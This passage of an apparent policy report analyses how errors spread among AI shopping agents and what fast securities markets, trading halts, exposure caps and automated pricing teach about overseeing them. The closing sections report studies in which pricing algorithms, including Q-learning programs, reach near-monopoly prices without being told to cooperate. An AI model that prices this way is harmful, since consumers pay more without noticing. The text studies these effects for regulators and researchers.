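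The response lag also matters far more when each error causes more than one further error on average. If every error causes two more a minute later, there are 2,047 errors after ten minutes and about 2.1 million after twenty. Doubling the lag from ten minutes to twenty therefore multiplies the loss by about a thousand, whereas in the basic formula it only doubles the loss.

Rules can lower *n* by making agents verify what they receive, limiting how many others rely on it, or restricting how agents delegate. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) models an agent that creates sub-agents, some of which receive authority to act and may pass it on. If each authorised agent creates five others and 10% of those receive authority, *n* is 0.5 and the expected number of authorised agents is two. At 30%, *n* is 1.5 and the number can grow indefinitely. Wang shows that even then, a shared risk budget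 limits the probability of harm if the system deducts from it before each action and sub-agents cannot copy it. Similarly, ten sub-agents that share one $500 cap can lose at most $500 in total, compared with $5,000 if each has its own cap.

Financial researchers have estimated a version of *n*, called the branching ratio, for price changes that trigger more price changes. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) put it between 0.7 and 0.8 after early 2007, which means each price change caused by outside news led to between 3.3 and 5 changes in total, including itself. The ratio had risen alongside algorithmic trading. *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013) disputes the rise. In its simulated data, the true ratio stayed at 1, but the earlier method gave a lower estimate that rose over the years because faster trading brought more of the feedback within the method's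 30-minute window. These studies also count price changes, most of which are not errors.

Experiments on groups of AI agents point in both directions. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in a group of cooperating agents and fitted a model like those used for epidemics. A small error starts to spread when

*β* × *ρ*(*A*) > *δ*

where *β* is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from another agent in one round, *ρ*(*A*) measures how densely the agents are connected, and *δ* is the share of agents that drop the claim each round. The fitted values of *β* ran from 0.37 to 0.92, depending on who could message whom. In the same fits *δ* was never above 0.025, which means that agents almost never abandoned a false claim once they had adopted it. By the end, between 82% and 100% of the agents held it.

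By contrast, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that unsupported claims decreased when answers passed along chains of up to three agents, each revising the previous answer. Over three agents, a score for such claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, though factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The two set-ups differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues followed one planted claim as agents reused it, while Jamshidi and colleagues scored whole answers that each agent could improve.

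No single *n* therefore applies to AI agents in general, but researchers can measure how errors spread in a particular system. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how strongly each agent passed on or corrected errors, then combined the results according to how the agents were connected. They predicted which systems were most vulnerable, and their rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.84 on average, where 1 would be perfect. A regulator or payment firm could in principle require a similar test before agents go into service, though this one used question-answering tasks rather than purchases.

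### Mistakes that many agents share

Correlated errors, unlike independent ones, do not cancel out across many agents. For *N* agents, the variance of their average error, a measure of how widely it swings, is

Var = *σ*² × [(1 − *ρ*)/*N* + *ρ*]

where *σ*² is the variance of one agent's error and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two agents, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. (This *ρ* has nothing to do with the *ρ*(*A*) above.) The first term in the brackets shrinks as agents are added, but the second does not.

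For example, if 10,000 agents each typically miss the right price by $20 in either direction, and their errors are independent, the average of their prices typically misses by 20 cents. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors raises that to more than $6.

When errors are correlated, losses arrive together, although the expected loss stays the same. This is harder on a company that must pay refunds from limited funds and on an agency that must handle all the complaints at once. But thousands of identical complaints are easier to recognise as a single fault if someone collects them in one place.

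Researchers have measured *ρ* more directly than the other quantities. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small model bet on the answers to quiz questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty carried hardly any more. The correlation fell to 0.40 across different model families.

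Buying from several suppliers may help less than this suggests. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of their behaviour that the gap between price and true value did not explain. More capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. Even a very large group of such models would have a variance of 0.010, about half a single model's 0.021. A rule requiring variety would therefore have to consider how models behave as well as who sells them.

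Whether similar behaviour does harm depends on the information the agents receive. In a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues, AI traders moved prices closer to true value when their information was sound. The researchers then gave every trader the same commentary, with the false claim that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, prices strayed five to seven times as far from true value as they did with traders who bought and sold at random. The simulation had one asset and a simple pricing rule, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real markets.

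### Corrections that arrive late

A late correction can add to the problem. Someone who adjusts a shower that takes ten seconds to respond will often make the water too hot, then too cold. The standard model is

*x*′(*t*) = −*k* × *x*(*t* − *T*)

where *x*(*t*) is how far a quantity such as a price is from its proper level at time *t*, and *x*′(*t*) is how fast that gap is changing. The strength of the correction is *k*, and *T* is now the age of the information behind it.

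Without a delay, the gap closes smoothly, but with one, the correction continues after the gap has closed and the price overshoots. When *kT* exceeds π/2 (about 1.57), each swing is larger than the last. At that threshold, the correction runs a quarter of a cycle late, so it is strongest just as the price passes through its proper level.

A platform that changes its prices each day by half of the gap it observes has a *k* of 0.5 per day. If its data are two days old, *kT* is 1 and the swings die out, but if they are four days old, *kT* is 2 and the swings grow. The platform could then get fresher data, or it could bring *kT* back to 1 by halving the strength of its corrections. An agency that must work with old data should likewise adjust its rules gently.

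This applies to repeated adjustments of prices, stock levels or credit limits. Refunds and halts that only stop transactions do not set off such swings.

Nobody seems to have measured *k* for AI agents in a real market. The closest figure comes from Ross and colleagues, whose simulated traders ordered between 1.15 and 1.51 more units for each dollar of mispricing. The traders that responded most strongly kept prices closest to true value, but all of them saw the current price in every round, so the experiment did not test strong corrections based on old information. The researchers also chose how much each order moved the price.

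### Rate multiplied by lag

The speed of transactions matters only in relation to how quickly someone or something can stop them. If an exchange handles 10,000 orders a second and halts one second after a fault begins, 10,000 orders go through before it stops. An agent that makes one purchase a minute will make 10,080 if nobody checks it for a week. If the error rate and the cost of each error are the same, the expected losses are nearly the same, even though the exchange is 600,000 times as fast.

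The lag *T* ends when the transactions stop, so a two-year lawsuit adds nothing to it if a cap or an alarm has already halted the agent. The lawsuit can still raise *a*, the loss on each transaction, if buyers give up or the defendant runs out of money while they wait. Slow courts are much more dangerous when a court order is the only way to stop the agent.

These models need measured inputs, but the measurements for AI agents come mostly from quizzes, synthetic tasks and simulated markets. They don't show what share of real purchases go wrong or the rate at which one shopping agent's mistake spreads to others. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) links market stability to five features of the agents, including their autonomy, their variety and how well supervisors can observe them, but describes its model as uncalibrated.

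The missing numbers matter most when *n* is close to 1. At *n* = 0.8 each error leads to five in total, and at *n* = 0.95 it leads to twenty, so a small mistake in estimating *n* can make a loss forecast wrong by a factor of four. A shared exposure cap sets a limit that does not depend on *n*.

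## What fast securities markets show

Stock and futures exchanges have handled transactions at machine speed for longer than any other institution. Their failures have also produced real measurements that the models of AI agents lack, such as how many wrong orders a faulty program sent, how long it ran and what it cost.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 900 points in less than five minutes. It recovered most of the loss in the next fifteen minutes, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the fall together.

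Their joint report begins its account at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. The company used a program set to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it finished.

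High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and resells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then sold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. In the 14 seconds before the low point, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

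In testimony after the crash, CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, said the last drop was 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds, on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. At 2:45:28 the exchange's circuit breaker software, Stop Logic, paused trading for five seconds. Stop orders are standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level, and Stop Logic guards against one order pushing the price far enough to trigger the next.

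Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but nothing traded. When the market reopened, prices steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing buyers back. The fund's program kept selling for several more minutes while prices climbed, which supports the view that a lack of buyers had been a bigger problem than heavy selling. But nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without the pause. The fund's role is also disputed. Golub and colleagues report that Nanex, a market-data company, found that most of the program's sales came after the low point.

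The five-second pause applied only to futures. Individual shares had no common halt. The New York Stock Exchange switched some of them to slower manual trading, but other exchanges kept trading them as usual. Many market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, turned off their software because prices looked wrong. Sell orders then reached "stub quotes", offers to buy at prices as low as a cent, which firms posted only to meet a formal duty to quote. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their prices a few minutes earlier. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) contrasts the orderly recovery in the company's futures with wide swings in a fund that tracked the same index. CME Group had an obvious interest in the comparison, but it fits the agencies' findings.

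Private investors lost money too. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, estimated that the fall had triggered more than $2 billion of individuals' stop-loss orders within half an hour. If the shares sold at 10% below the day's closing price, their owners lost more than $200 million. A stop-loss order is about the simplest instruction a consumer can give software. The brokers' systems carried out these orders as written, and because the customers had set no minimum price, the shares sold at whatever price was available.

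### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error in its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function that filled a customer's order by sending a series of smaller ones to the exchanges, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and they did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring it.

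From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30. The eighth server received 212 small customer orders and kept sending trades for orders it had already filled, because it had no working counter.

Over the next 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Its engineers looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

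Detecting the problem took up little of this response lag, because senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. But they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, and its figures were inaccurate at such volumes.

An exposure cap would have worked without anyone having to make a decision. Knight had set a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. The firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so a working cap would have stopped the orders almost at once. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions. At that rate, the loss on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000.

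The case also counts against the theory that firms will take precautions if they expect to pay for the harm. Knight bore the loss itself, so no slow court or missing claimant weakened its incentives. A second technician's check would have cost almost nothing. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after the market opened. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders. One failure cannot show how often firms overlook such risks, since nobody keeps a list of the faults other brokers caught in time.

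More than fourteen months later, Knight agreed to pay the SEC a comparatively modest penalty of $12 million. SEC (2013) describes the case as the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### Price jumps faster than human reaction

The Flash Crash was slow enough for people to watch as it happened. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched Nanex's records of American shares from 2006 to 2011 for events that end before anyone can respond. They counted cases where a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice a check. They found 18,520 such events, or more than ten per trading day.

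Johnson's explanation is that programs acting this fast have little time to process information and only a few strategies to choose from, so many of them do the same thing at once. This is a form of correlated error. In a University of Miami news release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson calls the result a "cyber mob" that attacks one part of the market.

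Other researchers accept that the events happen but doubt this explanation. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of the events, from four volatile months, and found that 68% began with an "intermarket sweep order", which trades immediately on a chosen exchange without searching for better prices elsewhere. American rules require the sender to respect the best price displayed on each exchange, but not the second-best or third-best. A large order can therefore use up every offer on one exchange, at worse and worse prices, while better ones are available on other exchanges. On 7 October 2008 shares in Goldman Sachs fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and then recovered. All but the first of the 58 trades involved were marked as intermarket sweep orders. If Golub and colleagues are right, regulators helped cause the problem and could reduce it by rewriting a rule.

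Feedback between machines should appear as many small orders that together move the price. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, looked for this pattern in 5,529 events in the shares of large American companies during 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single large order, which a person could have sent, had moved the best price by at least 0.5%. But their data recorded time only to the second, so they had to guess at the spacing of trades within each second.

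The newest study, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), uses much finer data. It counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded stocks. Much of the increase came from one day, 28 January 2021, which had a third of that year's events. Almost all of that day's events were in American Airlines shares during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet on a price fall rushed to buy because they had to. The biggest price jumps tended to come with small trading volumes, and the gap between buying and selling prices had usually begun to widen beforehand. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a momentary shortage of offers, which can arise when human or automated traders cancel orders. They did not have the full order book and do not rule out other causes.

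The evidence now favours a shortage of offers, rather than automated traders acting together, as the usual explanation for these sudden price changes, so a rule against fast traders would do little to prevent most of them. A human supervisor could not have intervened in time under either explanation. Quick rebounds do not help everyone, because they do not reverse sales made during the dip, and some prices recover little. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of prices had almost recovered after a single trade, while about 30% had regained less than a fifth of the change even after many more.

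### What regulators built

Exchanges and regulators responded with controls at several points, from before an order leaves the broker to long after the trade.

Trading halts were the first response to the crash. The SEC told Congress that, within weeks of the crash, the exchanges proposed a five-minute pause whenever an S&P 500 stock moved more than 10% in five minutes. A more refined system, Limit Up-Limit Down, began to replace this in 2013. Software continuously calculates each stock's average price over the previous five minutes and prohibits trades outside a band around it, typically 5% either way for large companies. If the market for a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, all exchanges stop trading the stock for at least five minutes. A separate rule, introduced after the 1987 crash, covers the entire market. It now stops trading everywhere for 15 minutes if the S&P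 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%.

These halts start at machine speed but give people time to react. How long they should last is uncertain. An advisory committee to the two agencies thought CME's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

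The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies before an order reaches an exchange. Most investors can trade on an exchange only through a broker, and the rule requires the broker's systems to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The systems must also reject orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

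On paper, the rule was what Knight needed, and it had applied to the firm for more than a year before the failure. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and concluded that they were sufficient, without asking what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error nobody noticed, confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Regulators had deliberated and adopted a sensible rule in time, but no one outside the firm had tested whether the software complied with it.

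Since January 2018, European Union rules have also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which cancels all their outstanding orders at once, and monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Britain kept these requirements after it left the EU. In a 2022 case in London, the fixed limits a bank had in place worked, but confirmation by a professional trader failed. The trader, who worked at Citigroup, meant to sell $58 million of shares that May but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. A pop-up window displayed 711 warnings about the order, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked past them. An algorithm then sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million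 two years later and criticised it for having no hard limit that would have rejected the whole order.

Exchanges can also undo trades. On the evening of the Flash Crash, they agreed to cancel every trade at least 60% away from the stock's price at 2:40 p.m., so a customer who had sold at 59% below that price did not get the shares back. The exchanges chose this threshold after the event. CME Group asked for uniform standards set in advance, and the exchanges later adopted them. The threshold is 3% to 10% for an error in a single stock, depending on the share price, and 30% when an event affects more than 20 stocks.

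Such rules can be strict; the exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, because prices in the others had not moved far enough. This protected the people on the other side of Knight's trades, who had traded in good faith. Cancellation is practical on a stock exchange because shares and money change hands at least a day after the trade, and every trade passes through a central clearing house. An exchange that reverses trades without clear authority may end up in court, as the crypto exchange Quoine did after it reversed trades with the firm B2C2.

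The consolidated audit trail only records market activity. Firms must report every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and options by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build it in 2012, after investigators of the Flash Crash had spent months piecing together data from different venues. Reporting began in 2020, ten years after the crash that prompted it.

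### Whether halts calm a market

The largest test of single-stock halts came on 24 August 2015. Fears about China's economy pushed American shares down sharply at the opening, and the exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Most of the halts involved exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares themselves. The halts, designed for one stock at a time, made these funds harder to price, because market makers price a fund by adding up the value of its contents. Some of the shares were halted and others had not yet opened, so market makers could not tell what the funds were worth and offered very low prices or none. Several funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned.

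Economists have also long worried about a magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it traps them, and so may bring it on. China seems to have had a clear example in January 2016. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in the main share index paused the market for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed it for the day. Both halts occurred on the rule's first day. Three days later, the index fell 5% within minutes of opening and reached 7% about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that night. The two thresholds were close together, and Chinese shares could fall that far on an ordinary bad day, so sellers had good reason to rush.

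American evidence is milder. Market-wide halts were triggered on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no significant magnet effect, though its members were judging a system they ran or used. Hautsch and Horvath's *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019) studied single-stock halts on the Nasdaq exchange. It found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a suitable price, but afterwards prices swung more and trading cost more. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause.

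Trading halts rely on software that can fail. In June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes the price bands stopped trading in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, worth over $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the mistaken trades the same day.

Trading halts appear to be good at stopping trades at absurd prices but less good at calming people down. They work best when their thresholds are well outside normal price movements and they cover every venue where the same or closely related products trade.

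### Slowing the market instead

Some economists would rather remove the reward for speed. On a continuous exchange, the first order to arrive trades first, even if it arrives only a millionth of a second before the next. Suppose news makes a share worth $10.05 while a market maker is still offering it at $10.00. The market maker tries to withdraw the offer, and other firms race to buy before it can. Market makers charge all their customers slightly more to cover the money they lose in these races.

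In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) measured such opportunities between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. A typical price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011. The profit from each gap hardly changed, so firms' heavy spending on speed had not competed it away. The economists propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. In the example, everyone who saw the news within that interval would have to bid against the others, and the price would rise towards $10.05. They add that regulators would find the record easier to follow because they would no longer need to establish which of two nearly simultaneous orders came first.

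*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses records of the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. In the shares of the largest British companies, firms raced to trade or cancel first about once a minute per stock. These races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The races cost investors about 0.005% of the amount traded, which adds up to around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Each investor's loss was too small to notice, so they could hardly have complained about it. Researchers could measure the cost only because a regulator had the power to demand the records.

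Speed bumps are a less radical version of the idea, and their effects depend on which traders they delay as well as for how long. The American exchange IEX passes incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. When IEX became a full exchange in 2016, trading costs in the wider market did not rise and may have fallen. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha delayed some orders by a few thousandths of a second but exempted certain traders who were offering to buy or sell. Haoming Chen and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that this helped the exempt traders avoid losses and raised costs on other exchanges.

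Few stock markets have adopted frequent batch auctions, and in 2020 Taiwan's exchange switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. Neither design would let a person review a trade, because even a tenth of a second, a long time for a trading engine, is far too short for a human. These reforms reduce what fast traders can take from slower ones, but oversight of errors still has to come from caps and halts.

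### Crypto markets without shared halts

Consumers trade directly on crypto exchanges, often with borrowed money. These exchanges never close and have no shared system for halting trading. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, crypto prices fell steeply. Within 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

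Software closed them automatically to protect the exchanges. A trader who puts up $1,000 can hold, for example, $10,000 of Bitcoin. If the price drops by nearly 10%, the $1,000 is almost gone and the exchange's software sells the position. That sale lowers the price further and may trigger the next trader's sale. No shared circuit breaker interrupted the chain of sales.

Lack of coordination between exchanges made matters worse. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token called USDe, meant to be worth a dollar, dropped to about 65 cents while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued its customers' collateral at its own depressed price, so it liquidated some traders' positions that would have stayed open on another platform. It later paid about $283 million in compensation. Some exchanges also ran short of buyers and forcibly closed customers' profitable positions to balance their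 books.

Halts might not have solved this. If only one exchange had stopped, its customers would have been unable to trade there while prices fell on the others. Similarly, when New York slowed trading in 2010, its competitors did not have to follow. A shared halt would require exchanges in many jurisdictions, some of them run by software with no obvious operator, to accept the same rule. Binance's customers were fortunate that the exchange was rich and wanted to keep them. Unlike many victims of online fraud, they could identify who had sold their assets, but the exchange largely decided for itself who deserved compensation.

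### Five seconds and ten years

Enforcement after the Flash Crash was much slower than the exchange's own response. In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from a family home in west London, at the request of American prosecutors. He had used software to place large orders to sell E-minis, which he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders believe that many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

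The dates of the two official reports come from CFTC (2010) and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

| Response to the Flash Crash | Time after the event |
|---|---|
| The futures exchange pauses trading | Under a second after the last sharp fall |
| Exchanges decide which trades to cancel | The same evening |
| Agencies publish preliminary findings | 12 days |
| Single-stock pauses begin | About 5 weeks |
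| Agencies publish their final report | Nearly 5 months |
| Police arrest Sarao | Nearly 5 years |
| Sarao's sentence | More than 9½ years |

The delay did harm because, according to the CFTC, Sarao continued to manipulate the market until 2015. The response to that offence took five years. No circuit breaker would have caught it, because each order looked valid on its own and only the pattern of cancellations revealed his intention.

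It is unclear whether Sarao helped cause the crash. The agencies' 2010 report explained the crash without mentioning him, and later analysis of the market data found it highly unlikely that his orders were responsible. Even excellent records may not establish a cause when many programs react to one another. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* recounts that after a sudden swing in the market for US government bonds on 15 October 2014, investigators examined data on individual participants and still found no clear, single cause. A victim who had to prove which firm caused a loss in such a market would struggle, no matter how quickly the court worked.

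### How far the lessons reach ordinary shoppers

This record shows that slow institutions can oversee very fast transactions if they set the rules beforehand and software applies them. It also shows that institutions tend to write the rules after a disaster, and that firms may not follow them. But consumers who buy goods through AI agents are in a different position from traders.

Almost every order for a listed American share passes through a registered broker, which can lose its licence, and then reaches one of a limited number of trading venues. A regulator can therefore halt trading in a stock everywhere by contacting a few dozen organisations. Retail has millions of merchants, and no one can order all of them to stop selling a product. Payment firms are the closest equivalent to brokers, since they see purchases from many shops and can decline them before the money moves. They could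 enforce an exposure cap much as brokers do, but a payment firm sees the amount and the merchant but often not what was bought.

Shares in a company are also identical, so software can recognise a bad price. If a stock traded at $40 a second ago, an offer of one cent is obviously wrong. But only the buyer knows whether a $95 pair of shoes is good value and the right width. The price bands that protect investors would therefore catch a television listed for $50,000 by mistake but miss most of the errors that a shopping agent is likely to make. A shoe sale is also harder to undo than a share trade, which can be cancelled by changing some entries in a database. Someone has to post the shoes back, and the merchant may be unable to resell them.

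Some differences between shopping and securities trading favour shoppers. A mistaken order for shoes does not lower the value of other people's shoes, so chains of errors like those of October 2025 are less likely, at least while agents buy goods for use and not for resale. Most goods also take days to arrive, which leaves time to cancel a mistaken order before dispatch if someone notices it.

Detection is the hardest thing to transfer from securities markets to consumer purchases. Exchanges notice trouble when a price that everyone can see moves. If a faulty update led thousands of shopping agents to make one wrong purchase each, at different shops, no price would move to trigger a circuit breaker. An alarm for purchases by agents would have to track something else, such as returns, disputes or repeated orders, and those records are spread across thousands of merchants and banks.

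## What automated pricing shows

Faulty pricing software is usually easy to spot. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) mentions a book about flies that two Amazon sellers priced by formula. One seller's program charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other's charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

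Pricing software that works as intended can do more harm than software that malfunctions, because buyers have no way to notice the harm. Someone who pays $15 for allergy tablets that would cost $14 in a more competitive market receives the right tablets at the advertised price. There is no faulty transaction to refund or series of them to stop, so exposure caps and circuit breakers do not help.

### Why a faster rival can raise prices

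Brown and MacKay recorded the prices of seven brands of allergy medicine at five large online retailers (Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens) every hour for about 18 months in 2018 and 2019. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily before dawn, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday. In the three days after a weekly retailer changed a price, the two fastest retailers changed their prices for the same product 13% and 34% more often than usual. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more than the fastest.

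Brown and MacKay's model shows why competition may be unhealthy even when quick firms undercut slow ones. Suppose two shops each pay $10 for a pack of tablets and each sell 100 packs a week when their prices are equal. For every dollar more that one shop charges, it loses 25 packs a week to the other.

| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's weekly profit | Fast shop's weekly profit |
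|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both change prices once a week, at the same moment | $14 | $14 | $400 | $400 |
| One can respond almost at once | $16 | $15 | $450 | $625 |

At $14 each, neither shop gains by changing its price alone. If one shop can change its price almost instantly, the slow shop has little reason to compete on price, because its rival will respond to any cut before many customers have switched. The slow shop does better to charge $16 and lose some customers to the fast shop, which charges $15. Both shops earn more than they did at $14, and buyers pay $275 a week more in total. Even a buyer whose AI agent always found the lowest price would pay $15 instead of $14.

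The shops have not agreed on anything. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown write that the fast firm "has simply outmaneuvered its slower rivals". A firm only has to be faster than its rivals to do this. The fast retailers in the data took two or three days to respond fully, slow enough for a person to follow.

If both shops could change prices equally often and each kept choosing its price afresh, the price would return to $14. But if both used fixed rules that followed the other's price up and down, the price in the model could be as high as a cartel would choose.

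Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices at the five retailers by 5.2%. If the same were true of all their online personal-care sales, shoppers would lose about $300 million a year. These figures come from a model fitted to the data, which assumes that the retailers had equal costs, with market shares inferred from Google searches. The differences in speed and price were observed, but the data alone cannot show that one caused the other.

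An Australian competition case that backfired provides better evidence of cause. Five large petrol retailers shared their prices every 15 or 30 minutes through a platform that drivers could not see. In 2014 the Australian regulator alleged that this helped them coordinate, and under the settlement one retailer left the platform. The other four could still see its prices, but it could no longer track theirs as quickly. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that margins then rose by 5.9 cents a litre at the retailer that had left and by 3.4 cents at its rivals, or roughly 50%. The slower retailer lost a third of its market share but still made slightly more profit. Brown and MacKay's model predicts this pattern, and the study observed it in real prices, though in a single case.

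A regulator that slows only some firms can therefore make matters worse. In a later theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) show that one fast firm could push prices up further by committing to a rule that undercuts its rival whenever the rival charges too little. In some cases consumers would be worse off than under a cartel. MacKay told the radio station WTOP that the research did not cover which companies do this.

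### German petrol stations

Petrol stations in Germany must report every price change to a public database, which helps drivers find cheap fuel but also lets pricing software track every competitor's prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues used these records to study what happened after such software became widely available in 2017.

No published list shows which stations bought the pricing software, so the researchers had to infer adoption from behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain that they looked for abrupt changes in four measures: how often a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to competitors, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this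 test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

A well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. To separate the software's effect from these other reasons, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it, since head offices often help pay for new technology. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

The comparison between areas matters more than the average because, if the software only predicted demand better, stations with no local competitors should gain too. In the first draft of their study, Assad and colleagues (2020) found no significant change in average margins at those stations. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by about 30% when both did. In the final version, the increase is almost 40% in areas with two or three stations that all adopted it.

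In those areas, stations became more likely to cut prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Margins began to increase only about a year after adoption, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. But the researchers never saw the software and do not know whether competing stations used the same product. Brown and MacKay point out that fixed rules that follow a rival's price could also explain the result.

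The German result also does not fit well with the idea that one fast firm is enough to raise prices. This may be because stations without the software already changed their prices several times a day, so a single adopter gained little advantage in speed.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Simulations let researchers see inside the software, which the German data did not allow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and keeps a running score of the profit each one brings. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Their profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

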